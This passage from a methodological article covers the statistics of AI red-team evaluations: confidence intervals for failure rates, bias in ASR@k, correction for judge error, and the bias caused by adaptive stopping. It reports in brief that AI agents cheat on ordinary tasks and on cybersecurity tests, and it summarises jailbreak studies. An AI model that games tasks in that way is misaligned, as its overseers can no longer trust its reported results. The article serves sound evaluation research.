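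That approach needs a reasonable number of requests. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated several texts per person, which resemble repeated attempts on the same request. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, redrawing whole people gave 91.7% coverage even after an adjustment for small samples. Redrawing both people and their texts gave 94.7%, but Anglin was estimating a plain proportion, for which also redrawing the texts does no harm.

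### Three better intervals for a failure rate

The textbook interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is c/n plus or minus 1.96 times its estimated standard error. It treats c/n as approximately normally distributed, which the central limit theorem justifies for large samples. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval has zero width, like the bootstrap's. Three alternatives avoid this.

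The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound to any number of failures, c. Its lower end is the p at which the chance of c or more failures is 2.5%, and its upper end is the p at which the chance of c or fewer is 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p, and usually higher, because failures come in whole numbers. If a test finds no failures, a team that only needs an upper bound on p can put the whole 5% on the upper side, which gives the 13.9% bound for 20 attempts.

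The Wilson interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of c/n, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed rate. Solving for p gives

(c + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(c(n − c)/n + z²/4),

where z = 1.96. The center of the interval is approximately the observed rate after adding two failures and two harmless attempts.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this updated distribution. If the prior is right, p has a 95% probability of being in the interval.

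| Method | p, from 0 failures in 20 | p, from 2 failures in 20 | ASR@10, from 2 failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 16.8% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 12% to 98% |
| Wilson | 0 to 16.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 25% to 97% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 3.0% to 30.4% | 27% to 97% |
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −3.1% to 23.1% | below 0 to 93% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 25% | 0 to 94% |

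The last column applies the formula for ASR@10 to both ends of the interval for p. Since ASR@10 rises with p, the new interval contains the true ASR@10 exactly when the old one contains the true p, so the coverage does not change. The method works even when k is greater than n, where no unbiased estimate of ASR@k exists. With 2 failures in 20 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson interval for ASR@100 is 71% to nearly 100%, assuming later attempts are like the first 20.

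All of these methods also assume that the team fixed n in advance. If the team instead stops when the results look good enough, it needs anytime-valid methods.

### How the intervals perform in small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 observations), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated this five times. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples per dataset.

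Wald and bootstrap intervals were too narrow at every sample size, especially the smallest. Even with 100 observations, the 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. When questions came in related groups, only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

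This comparison favors the Bayesian interval. Its prior was the same uniform distribution that generated the true rates, so its average coverage was guaranteed to be correct. Bowyer and colleagues report that in simulations with a wrong prior, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the central-limit methods. The uniform distribution also describes red teaming poorly, because most failure rates there may be below 5%, while only about one in twenty true rates in their main simulation was that low.

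A later simulation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) covers low rates in more detail. It used 12 fixed rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and sample size. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the rates. The last column gives the lowest coverage for any single combination.

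| Method | n = 15 | n = 30 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and "strongly" advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations. Arawjo's results for single rates agree with those of Bowyer and colleagues, though Arawjo criticizes their Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions.

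The Bayesian method probably does worst when the true rate is 2% and there are 10 attempts. With a uniform prior, one failure in 10 gives an interval that starts at 2.3%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever a test finds a failure, which happens in about 18% of tests. These misses all overstate the risk. The bootstrap's worst cases are more dangerous because it gives a rate of exactly zero for most models that fail 2% of the time.

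The bootstrap does better when rates are moderate. On samples from real benchmarks, Arawjo measured bootstrap coverage of 85.5% with 15 observations and 95.3% with 100, probably because few of those benchmarks had success rates near 0 or 100%. A red team testing a well-defended model can't count on moderate rates.

Anglin reached similar conclusions with samples of 10 to 250 and rates equivalent to failure rates of 5% to 50%. The paper also proposes a repair for statistics that have no interval formula of their own, such as a ratio of rates. The analyst adds one made-up failure and one made-up harmless attempt to the data before resampling, which brought coverage to 95% or more for simple proportions. After 20 attempts with no failures, the repaired bootstrap gives an interval of 0 to 13.6% for p. Its upper limit is a little below that of the exact two-sided interval, but much better than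 zero.

The Wilson interval is a good default for a single failure rate. For a claim that the rate is below some limit, the Clopper-Pearson bound is better because its coverage is guaranteed.

### Intervals in published red-team work

Some recent papers on attacks use Wilson intervals. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests attacks on models that read images, with 100 attempts per model. Its best attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 85% of the time (Wilson interval 76.7% to 90.7%), and the paper warns against reading much into a one-point lead over a rival attack. *Cortex* (2026), a report on a system for controlling coding agents, gives both a Wilson interval and a bootstrap interval computed by resampling whole test cases. It notes that the bootstrap interval shrinks to a point when all cases have the same result, and that this is not evidence of certainty.

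A good interval formula does not help much if n counts related results as independent. *The Great Pretender* calculates Wilson intervals from 5,000 results, using 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. The formula treats all 5,000 as independent, although results for the same prompt are probably similar. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. The design effect is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if the results were independent. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect here would be 3, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which studies AI systems that check code, resamples whole problems and labels its Wilson intervals as too narrow.

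The number of requests also needs a justification. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a bootstrap analysis to argue that its 200 harmful questions were enough, because adding more would narrow the intervals only slightly. This is reasonable for middling success rates, but a bootstrap would make almost any number look sufficient for an attack that never succeeds.

Developers often don't publish the numbers needed to calculate an interval. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and attempts. It came from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not say how many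 of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response.

### When a bias correction is worth making

For the team with 2 failures in 20 attempts, the exact subset estimator raises the estimate of ASR@10 from 65% to 76%. This 11-point correction is small compared with the interval, which runs from 12% to 98%, so a report on a single request should give priority to the interval.

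Bias correction becomes more useful when averaging over many requests, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the bias in place. Suppose R requests all have the same p. Let B be the bias of the plug-in estimate for one request, V its variance, and D the amount by which correcting the bias increases that variance. The mean squared error of the average is V/R + B² without the correction and (V + D)/R with it. The correction therefore reduces the mean squared error when R is greater than D/B².

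The textbook expansion gives both quantities. From the approximate bias formula for ASR@k,

B² ≈ k²(k − 1)²p²(1 − p)^(2k−2) / (4n²).

The extra variance arises because the plug-in estimate and its correction tend to be high or low together when p is below 1/k. To the same accuracy,

D ≈ k²(k − 1)p(1 − p)^(2k−2)(1 − kp) / n².

Most of the factors cancel, including n, and the correction pays when

R > 4(1 − kp) / ((k − 1)p).

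For ASR@2 at p = 0.1, the correction is worthwhile once there are more than 32 requests. For ASR@10 at p = 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of 40 requests, and adding up all possible tests of 20 attempts gives 43. When p is 1/k or higher, the formula gives zero or less, so the correction is worthwhile almost immediately. In the running case, two requests are enough.

With 100 requests, correcting ASR@10 reduces the mean squared error if p is above about 0.4%. At lower rates, the uncorrected average is slightly more accurate by this measure, though it still underestimates ASR@10 on average.

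### What a clean test can establish

An upper bound says which failure rates a clean test makes implausible. Kaur asks a related question: how far should a clean test shift someone's belief that a model is safe? The analysis compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p and an acceptable rate of half that. A clean test of n attempts multiplies the odds in favor of the elevated rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

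If the elevated rate is 1%, 138 attempts without a failure halve the odds that the model has that rate, and 458 divide them by ten. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for all three of these sample sizes. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, however, a run through AdvBench without a failure multiplies the odds by only 0.77, and a model with that rate would produce such a run 59% of the time.

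The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and regards deploying an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a clean test to divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100, which takes 915 attempts when the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If a developer can run at most 100,000 attempts, a clean test cannot even halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that safety claims about such rare harms need other kinds of evidence.

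Kaur also calculates a crossing rate, at which a clean test and a test with exactly one failure provide equally strong evidence. It is approximately 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 attempts. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test only below this rate. At an elevated rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure on a logarithmic scale.

When the elevated rate is more than twice the crossing rate, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because the elevated rate would have produced more. At a rate of 1%, for example, 520 attempts would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one is reassuring. A clean test and a single failure support opposite conclusions, with the clean test giving the stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

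All these figures assume that attempts are approximately independent. Benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, which produces a design effect of 3.4. With that design effect, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, which is enough to halve the odds at a 1% rate but too few for the other two standards.

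Kaur warns that dividing n by the design effect is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model for the final bound. In the test with 10 clean attempts on each of 20 requests, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 1.5% if attempts are independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within requests, the rough method gives 2.8% and the beta-binomial model gives 2.1%.

A clean test is also uninformative if the attack would have failed against an unsafe model. Kaur proposes checking this by measuring how often the attack succeeds on a model known to be capable of the harmful behavior. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, even five independent failed attacks divide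 the odds by less than eight. Repeated attacks are independent only if the attacker starts afresh each time. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has therefore completed only one trial.

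## Comparing models and allowing for judge error

Developers often express a safety improvement as a ratio. Suppose a team makes 50 attempts before a change to a model and sees 6 failures, then makes 50 attempts on a fresh set of requests after the change and sees 2. The observed failure rate has fallen from 12% to 4%. The ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.333, so the team might announce that the change removed two thirds of harmful outputs. That ratio is a biased estimate, and it also depends on how accurately the judge labeled the 100 outputs. (The counts are an illustration, and the calculations on them apply general statistics to red teaming.)

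### Why the ratio is too high

Write p₀ for the true failure rate before the change and p₁ for the rate after it. The observed rate after the change is an unbiased estimate of p₁, so the bias comes entirely from dividing by an uncertain baseline. If the baseline test had found 3 failures instead of 6, the ratio would have doubled to 0.667, but 9 failures would have lowered it only to 0.222. The increases outweigh the decreases, and the average ratio is too high by a factor of about

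1 + (1 − p₀)/(np₀),

which is 1.15 for p₀ = 0.12 and n = 50. Adding up all possible tests gives a larger error. If the true rates are 12% and 4%, the ratio averages 0.405 over tests with at least one baseline failure, which is 22% too high. About one baseline test in 600 finds no failures and gives no ratio at all. An inflated ratio understates the improvement, so this bias at least errs on the side of caution.

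Only the baseline attempts contribute to the leave-one-out jackknife estimate of bias, because the ratio is linear in the rate after the change. Leaving out one of the 6 baseline failures gives a ratio of 0.04/(5/49) = 0.392, and leaving out one of the 44 harmless attempts gives 0.04/(6/49) = 0.327. The 50 ratios average 0.33451, which is 0.00117 above the original ratio. Multiplying this difference by 49 gives an estimated bias of 0.057 and a corrected ratio of 0.276.

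The split-sample jackknife gives four different answers, depending on how the 6 failures fall between two halves of 25.

| Baseline failures in the two halves | Probability | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 33% | 0.333 |
| 4 and 2 | 48% | 0.292 |
| 5 and 1 | 17% | 0.067 |
| 6 and 0 | 2% | undefined |

The jackknife is unreliable with so few failures, although its estimate looks reasonable here. With only 2 baseline failures, it would have changed a ratio of 1.0 to 0.06. Across all tests with at least 2 baseline failures, the minimum the jackknife needs, the uncorrected ratio averages 0.387 and the jackknifed ratio averages 0.267. The true ratio is 0.333, so the correction overshoots and makes the change look better than it was.

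A simpler fix that works better is to add one failure and one attempt to the baseline, which makes the baseline rate 7/51 and the ratio 0.291. For a binomial count c, the average of (n + 1)/(c + 1) is exactly (1 − (1 − p)^(n+1))/p, which is very close to 1/p unless np is small. The adjusted ratio therefore averages 0.333 in this example, and it is defined even when the baseline test finds no failures.

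These adjustments are small compared with the noise. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio, calculated on the log scale, runs from 0.07 to 1.57, so the data are compatible with an increase in failures. The difference between the two rates, 8 percentage points, needs no bias correction, but its standard error is 5.4 points.

### When both models face the same requests

Sending the same 50 requests to both versions usually makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult request is difficult for both. The analysis then has to account for which requests failed on each version, as well as how many. The next table shows the most and the least that the old version's 6 failures and the new version's 2 can overlap, with one attempt per request.

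| | New failures all on requests that failed before | No request fails both times |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail | 2 | 0 |
| Only the old version fails | 4 | 6 |
| Only the new version fails | 0 | 2 |
| Neither fails | 44 | 42 |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| Ratio after leave-one-out jackknife | 0.333 | 0.268 |

McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the two versions disagree. If the versions are equally safe, each of those requests is equally likely to count against either one. With four disagreements, the probability that all four count against the same version is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125.

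For paired data, the jackknife has to leave out each request in turn, together with both versions' results. In the first column, every request that failed on the new version had also failed on the old one, so the ratio is the share of old failures that persist, 2 out of 6. An ordinary proportion like this is unbiased, so the corrected ratio equals the original. An analyst who treated the two sets of results as separate samples would incorrectly report 0.276 in both columns.

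If the team makes several attempts per request, it can subtract one version's failure rate from the other's on each request and average the differences. It can calculate the standard error from the spread of these differences. A bootstrap should likewise redraw requests, keeping both versions' attempts at each request together.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far, the judge has been right every time. A judge's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the judge labels a harmful output harmful, and specificity, t, is the probability that it labels a harmless output harmless. The judge's positive labels therefore come from two sources, harmful outputs that it catches and harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If m is the probability that the judge labels an output harmful, then

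m = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Several recent papers apply it to model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, estimates s and t from a calibration set (a sample of outputs that people have also labeled) and puts the estimates into the formula.

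At low failure rates, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. Suppose the judge flags 10% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 95%, the corrected rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. If its specificity is 97%, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.87, or 8.0%. If its specificity is 90%, false alarms would account for every flagged output and the corrected rate would be zero. Sensitivity matters much less: with specificity at 97%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 8.0% to 9.1%. Most outputs are harmless, so the judge has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a harmful output.

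False alarms affect a ratio more than a difference. If the judge has the same sensitivity s and specificity t before and after the change, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by s + t − 1. With 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the observed fall from 12% to 4% corrects to a fall from 10.3% to 1.1%. The difference grows from 8 points to 9.2, but the ratio drops from 0.33 to 0.11. With 95% specificity, the difference is 9.4 points, and the corrected rate after the change is −1.2% because the judge flagged fewer outputs than its false alarm rate alone would produce. In either case, the team could defend a claim of a nine-point fall but has little basis for any particular ratio.

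### Resampling the judge as well as the attempts

Resampling the attempts cannot detect judge error, because every redrawn sample reuses the judge's original labels. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, the redrawn samples will, on average, contain those mistakes at the same rate as the original data. Collecting more attempts narrows the interval around a failure rate that is still wrong.

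The remedy is to resample the judge's validation results too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a validation set, the model had recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds redrew whole papers, redrew both validation counts from binomial distributions, and applied the correction to the results. For a red team, the equivalent steps are:

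1. Redraw whole requests with replacement, keeping each request's attempts together, and compute the share of outputs labeled harmful.
2. Redraw the harmful validation outputs and compute sensitivity. Do the same with the harmless ones to get specificity.
3. Put the three numbers into the Rogan-Gladen formula.
4. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected rates.

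Suppose the judge flags 20 of 200 independent attempts, and on the validation set it catches 36 of 40 harmful outputs and clears 96 of 100 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 7.0%. Its standard error is 2.5 points if the analyst resamples only the attempts and 3.3 points if the analyst also resamples the validation set. With 2,000 attempts and the same validation set, the standard errors are 0.8 and 2.3 points, so an interval that ignored uncertainty in the judge's error rates would be about a third of the proper width. Uncertainty about specificity contributes about thirty times as much variance as uncertainty about sensitivity, even though the validation set has more harmless outputs than harmful ones. In a case like this, about nine in ten labels should go to harmless outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes an adaptive way to divide the labels that shortens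 the interval.

The corrected rate is slightly biased because its denominator contains estimates. In this example the bias is about −0.03 points, a hundredth of the standard error, so correcting it with a jackknife would make no practical difference.

If a judge makes no mistakes on the validation set, every bootstrap resample is also free of mistakes, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing sensitivity and specificity from Bayesian distributions that allow for mistakes not yet seen. It corrected the results of two experimental conditions separately, using 48 validation cases for each. The correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval that included zero. A separate language-model rater gave a difference of 7.0 points. The paper concludes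 that 48 cases per condition are too few to support a corrected headline figure.

Smaller validation sets can produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of similar instability when s + t − 1 is small, meaning the judge does little better than guessing.

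A confidence interval does not help if the judge's error rates are wrong for the outputs being tested. When *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected 35 accuracy figures for model judges, 30 came out above 100%, and 28 of those had intervals entirely above 100%. The paper attributes this to the correction, not to sampling noise.

### Labeling a sample of the outputs under test

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs from the test itself, and the analyst uses the judge's labels on the remaining outputs to reduce the noise. The estimate is

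human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample),

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If people find 7% of a 200-output sample harmful, while the judge flags 11% of that sample and 10% of all 2,000 outputs, the estimate with λ = 1 is 6%. For any fixed λ the bracketed difference averages zero, so the judge's mistakes cause no bias. They only make the adjustment less useful.

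*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the Rogan-Gladen correction and finds that prediction-powered inference can have lower variance. However, prediction-powered inference needs a separate labeled sample for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that a team can reuse a Rogan-Gladen validation set across models, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on all of them.

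### Retries multiply false alarms

Judge error distorts ASR@k more than it distorts a plain failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless output with probability f, then k harmless outputs produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k, as Nguyen and colleagues note. With f = 3%, a model that never fails would appear to have an ASR@10 of 26%. This calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that always misreads the same kind of refusal would concentrate its false alarms on fewer requests.

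The judge's sensitivity and specificity for single outputs can't be applied directly to an observed ASR@10, which describes groups of ten outputs. For one request, the team can correct the failure rate and then convert it to ASR@k. For an average over many requests, having people check whole groups of attempts is safer and fits Nguyen and colleagues' advice to validate the complete selection procedure.

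*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the probability that an output flagged as harmful really is harmful. In one comparison, this adjustment moved the attack that makes repeated random changes to the request from the highest success rate to the lowest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

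A judge's precision depends on the failure rate, so precision measured on one test does not apply to another with a different failure rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a precision of 72% when 8% of outputs are harmful, but 23% when 1% are. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision also does not account for harmful outputs that the judge missed.

### How far judges disagree

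The largest disagreements between judges come from crude scoring rules. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack's success rate was 96.0%. With a Qwen3 judge that checked whether the response answered the request, the rate was 2.7%. Of 50 final responses from the model Vicuna, 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

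*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, an open-source tool that runs standard attacks against a model and reports success rates. The researchers labeled each response from three models twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, most of which match patterns in the text, and once with the model Grok-4.1. The labels disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

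A third model, GPT-5.2, served as the reference. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators 72%, although Garak's were more accurate in four of the 22 categories. A majority vote of three model judges did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone. The reference was also imperfect, matching a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. Their error bars use the judge's full disagreement rate, which assumes that all its mistakes go the same way, so the typical error is probably smaller.

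Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. They then applied eight evaluators from this literature to the same 2,080 responses, which came from two attacks on two Llama models. One of the researchers labeled the 1,040 responses from one attack and found 48 harmful. The table shows how four of the evaluators did on those responses, with percentages calculated from the reported misses and false alarms.

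| Evaluator | Harmful responses caught, of 48 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 992 | Specificity | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 85% | 27 | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 94% | 20 | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 56% | 6 | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 27% | 45 | 95.5% | 5.6% |

The human labels give a failure rate of 4.6%. OpenAI Moderation's estimate is closer to this than Llama Guard 3's, even though it misses nearly three quarters of the harmful responses, because its false alarms partly offset its misses. A close estimate of the failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge labels individual responses accurately. Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one explicit reference rather than the truth, since another annotator could set a different threshold for harm.

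### When the judge errs differently on two models

In the same data, each evaluator's error differed between the two models, which is why a shared correction can fail. The models were about equally vulnerable by the human labels, with failure rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Either model could therefore appear safer, depending on the evaluator.

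The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 but 10 of the 26 from Llama-3. Most of the ones it missed from Llama-3 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the pooled error rates from the table would give failure rates of 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3. The correction would widen a false gap from 2.5 points to 4.5 because it assumes the classifier is equally sensitive to both models' failures.

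Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two models with the same failure rate appear to differ, even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In their example, each model fails half the time and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each model's outputs, yet the expected failure rates based on its labels are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge had 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on one model, and 90% and 70% on the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

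A few errors can decide a comparison if they fall more on one side than the other. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* counted how many labels would have to change to erase each difference it found. For one comparison, changing 7 of 600 labels was enough.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

Even with accurate labels, two failure rates are not comparable if they describe different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify a comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which rules out comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-attempt rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate validly measures its probability, so the requests must be harmful and the judge must apply the intended definition of harm.

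Chouldechova and colleagues found problems of both kinds in a large study by Chu and colleagues that compared attacks. The study gave each attack about 50 tries but sent each plain request only once as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2-7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses highly random, the baseline success rate was 83%. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, as measured by a somewhat different judge. They also reviewed ten requests that the study had classified as prohibited political activity under OpenAI's policy. Complying with only one of them would clearly break the policy, and complying with two clearly would not.

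The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, meets the coherence condition better than most published comparisons. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and averages each model's cheating rate across them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

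Gemini's measured cheating rate is ten times Astra's, but that ratio is very uncertain because Astra's rate is. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times. In a scenario with one variant, a single cheating run adds 0.8 points to a model's average, so one run could account for Astra's entire score. The exact number of runs is unclear, but it cannot be 125 for every model, because another model scored 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. Since all the models faced the same scenarios, a paired analysis of the results for each scenario would support firmer conclusions than comparing such intervals. The judge's specificity also matters at these rates. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest runs, false alarms would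 make up more than half of Astra's 0.8%.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has measured cheating on cybersecurity tests with a model as the judge. It checked the judge against known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it misses, and describes its rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the judge flagged GPT-5.4 in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. False alarms would raise this figure, offsetting some or all of the effect of missed cases. If the judge caught every case but had a specificity of 97%, the corrected rate would be 11.4%. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, but the rate is a lower bound only if few remain.

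## How adaptive red teaming breaks the assumptions

The corrections described so far assume that the team fixed the number of attempts and the attack used on each one before seeing any results. But red teams often stop once the model fails, try promising attacks more often, report the attack that did best, or read each refusal before writing the next prompt. A test is adaptive if earlier results influence what the team tries next or when it stops.

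Adaptive testing can bias even the plain failure rate c/n, which needs no correction in a planned test. The jackknife and the bootstrap can't detect this bias because they recompute the estimate from reduced or resampled versions of the finished record, without rerunning the decisions that produced it. For c/n, their bias estimate is always zero. The theory in this section comes from research on sequential experiments and economic panels, and the red-team calculations apply it to invented cases.

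### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose a team keeps sending a request until the model fails, then stops. If T is the number of attempts, the record contains exactly one failure and the observed rate is 1/T. With p = 0.1, the team fails the model on its first attempt 10% of the time and reports a rate of 100%. Another 9% of the time it stops on the second attempt and reports 50%. Unusually long runs do little to offset these results, because even a run of 30 attempts gives 3.3%, which is less than 7 points below the truth. Averaged over all possible stopping points, the observed rate is

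p·ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

which is 0.256 at p = 0.1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) use the same formula as an example in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* A limit on the number of attempts barely helps. If the team gives up after 20 harmless responses and records a rate of zero, the average is still 0.251.

Shin and colleagues also prove a general formula for the bias of an observed average when the number of observations, N, depends on the results:

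bias = −Cov(observed average, N) / E[N].

By Wald's identity, which holds under adaptive stopping too, the expected number of failures equals p times the expected number of attempts. Here p is 0.1 and the expected number of attempts is 10, which gives the one failure that every record contains. The bias arises because shorter records have higher observed failure rates. The covariance of the observed rate 1/T and the number of attempts T is 1 − 0.256 × 10, or −1.56, and dividing by −10 gives a bias of 0.156.

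None of the corrections detects this bias, so they all leave the rate at 1/T. If the team stops on its fifth attempt, for example, the bootstrap redraws five results from those five, as if the team had always planned to make five attempts. Averaging 1/T over many requests doesn't remove the upward bias, since it is the same for each request.

For ASR@k, the corrections increase the bias. The plug-in estimate of ASR@10 is too low in a planned test but too high in a test that stops at the first failure, where it averages about 0.73 when the true value is 0.651. The jackknife still raises it, because it corrects only for the curvature of the formula. If the tenth attempt is the first failure, the plug-in estimate equals the true value of 0.651, and the leave-one-out jackknife changes it to 0.908.

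Best-of-N jailbreaking is an attack that sends many random variations of a request. Feng and colleagues note that the paper introducing it estimated ASR@k from runs that ended at the first success.

The direction of the bias depends on the stopping rule. Shin and colleagues cite a 1968 result that stopping when an observed average first rises above a preset limit biases that average upward, provided the limit is certain to be crossed eventually. A developer hoping for a clean result might instead plan 20 attempts but stop after 10 if all of them are harmless. At p = 0.1, 35% of tests stop early, and the average observed rate falls to 8.3%. An early failure makes the test longer, so the covariance between the observed rate and the number of attempts is positive and the bias is negative.

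### Repeating what worked

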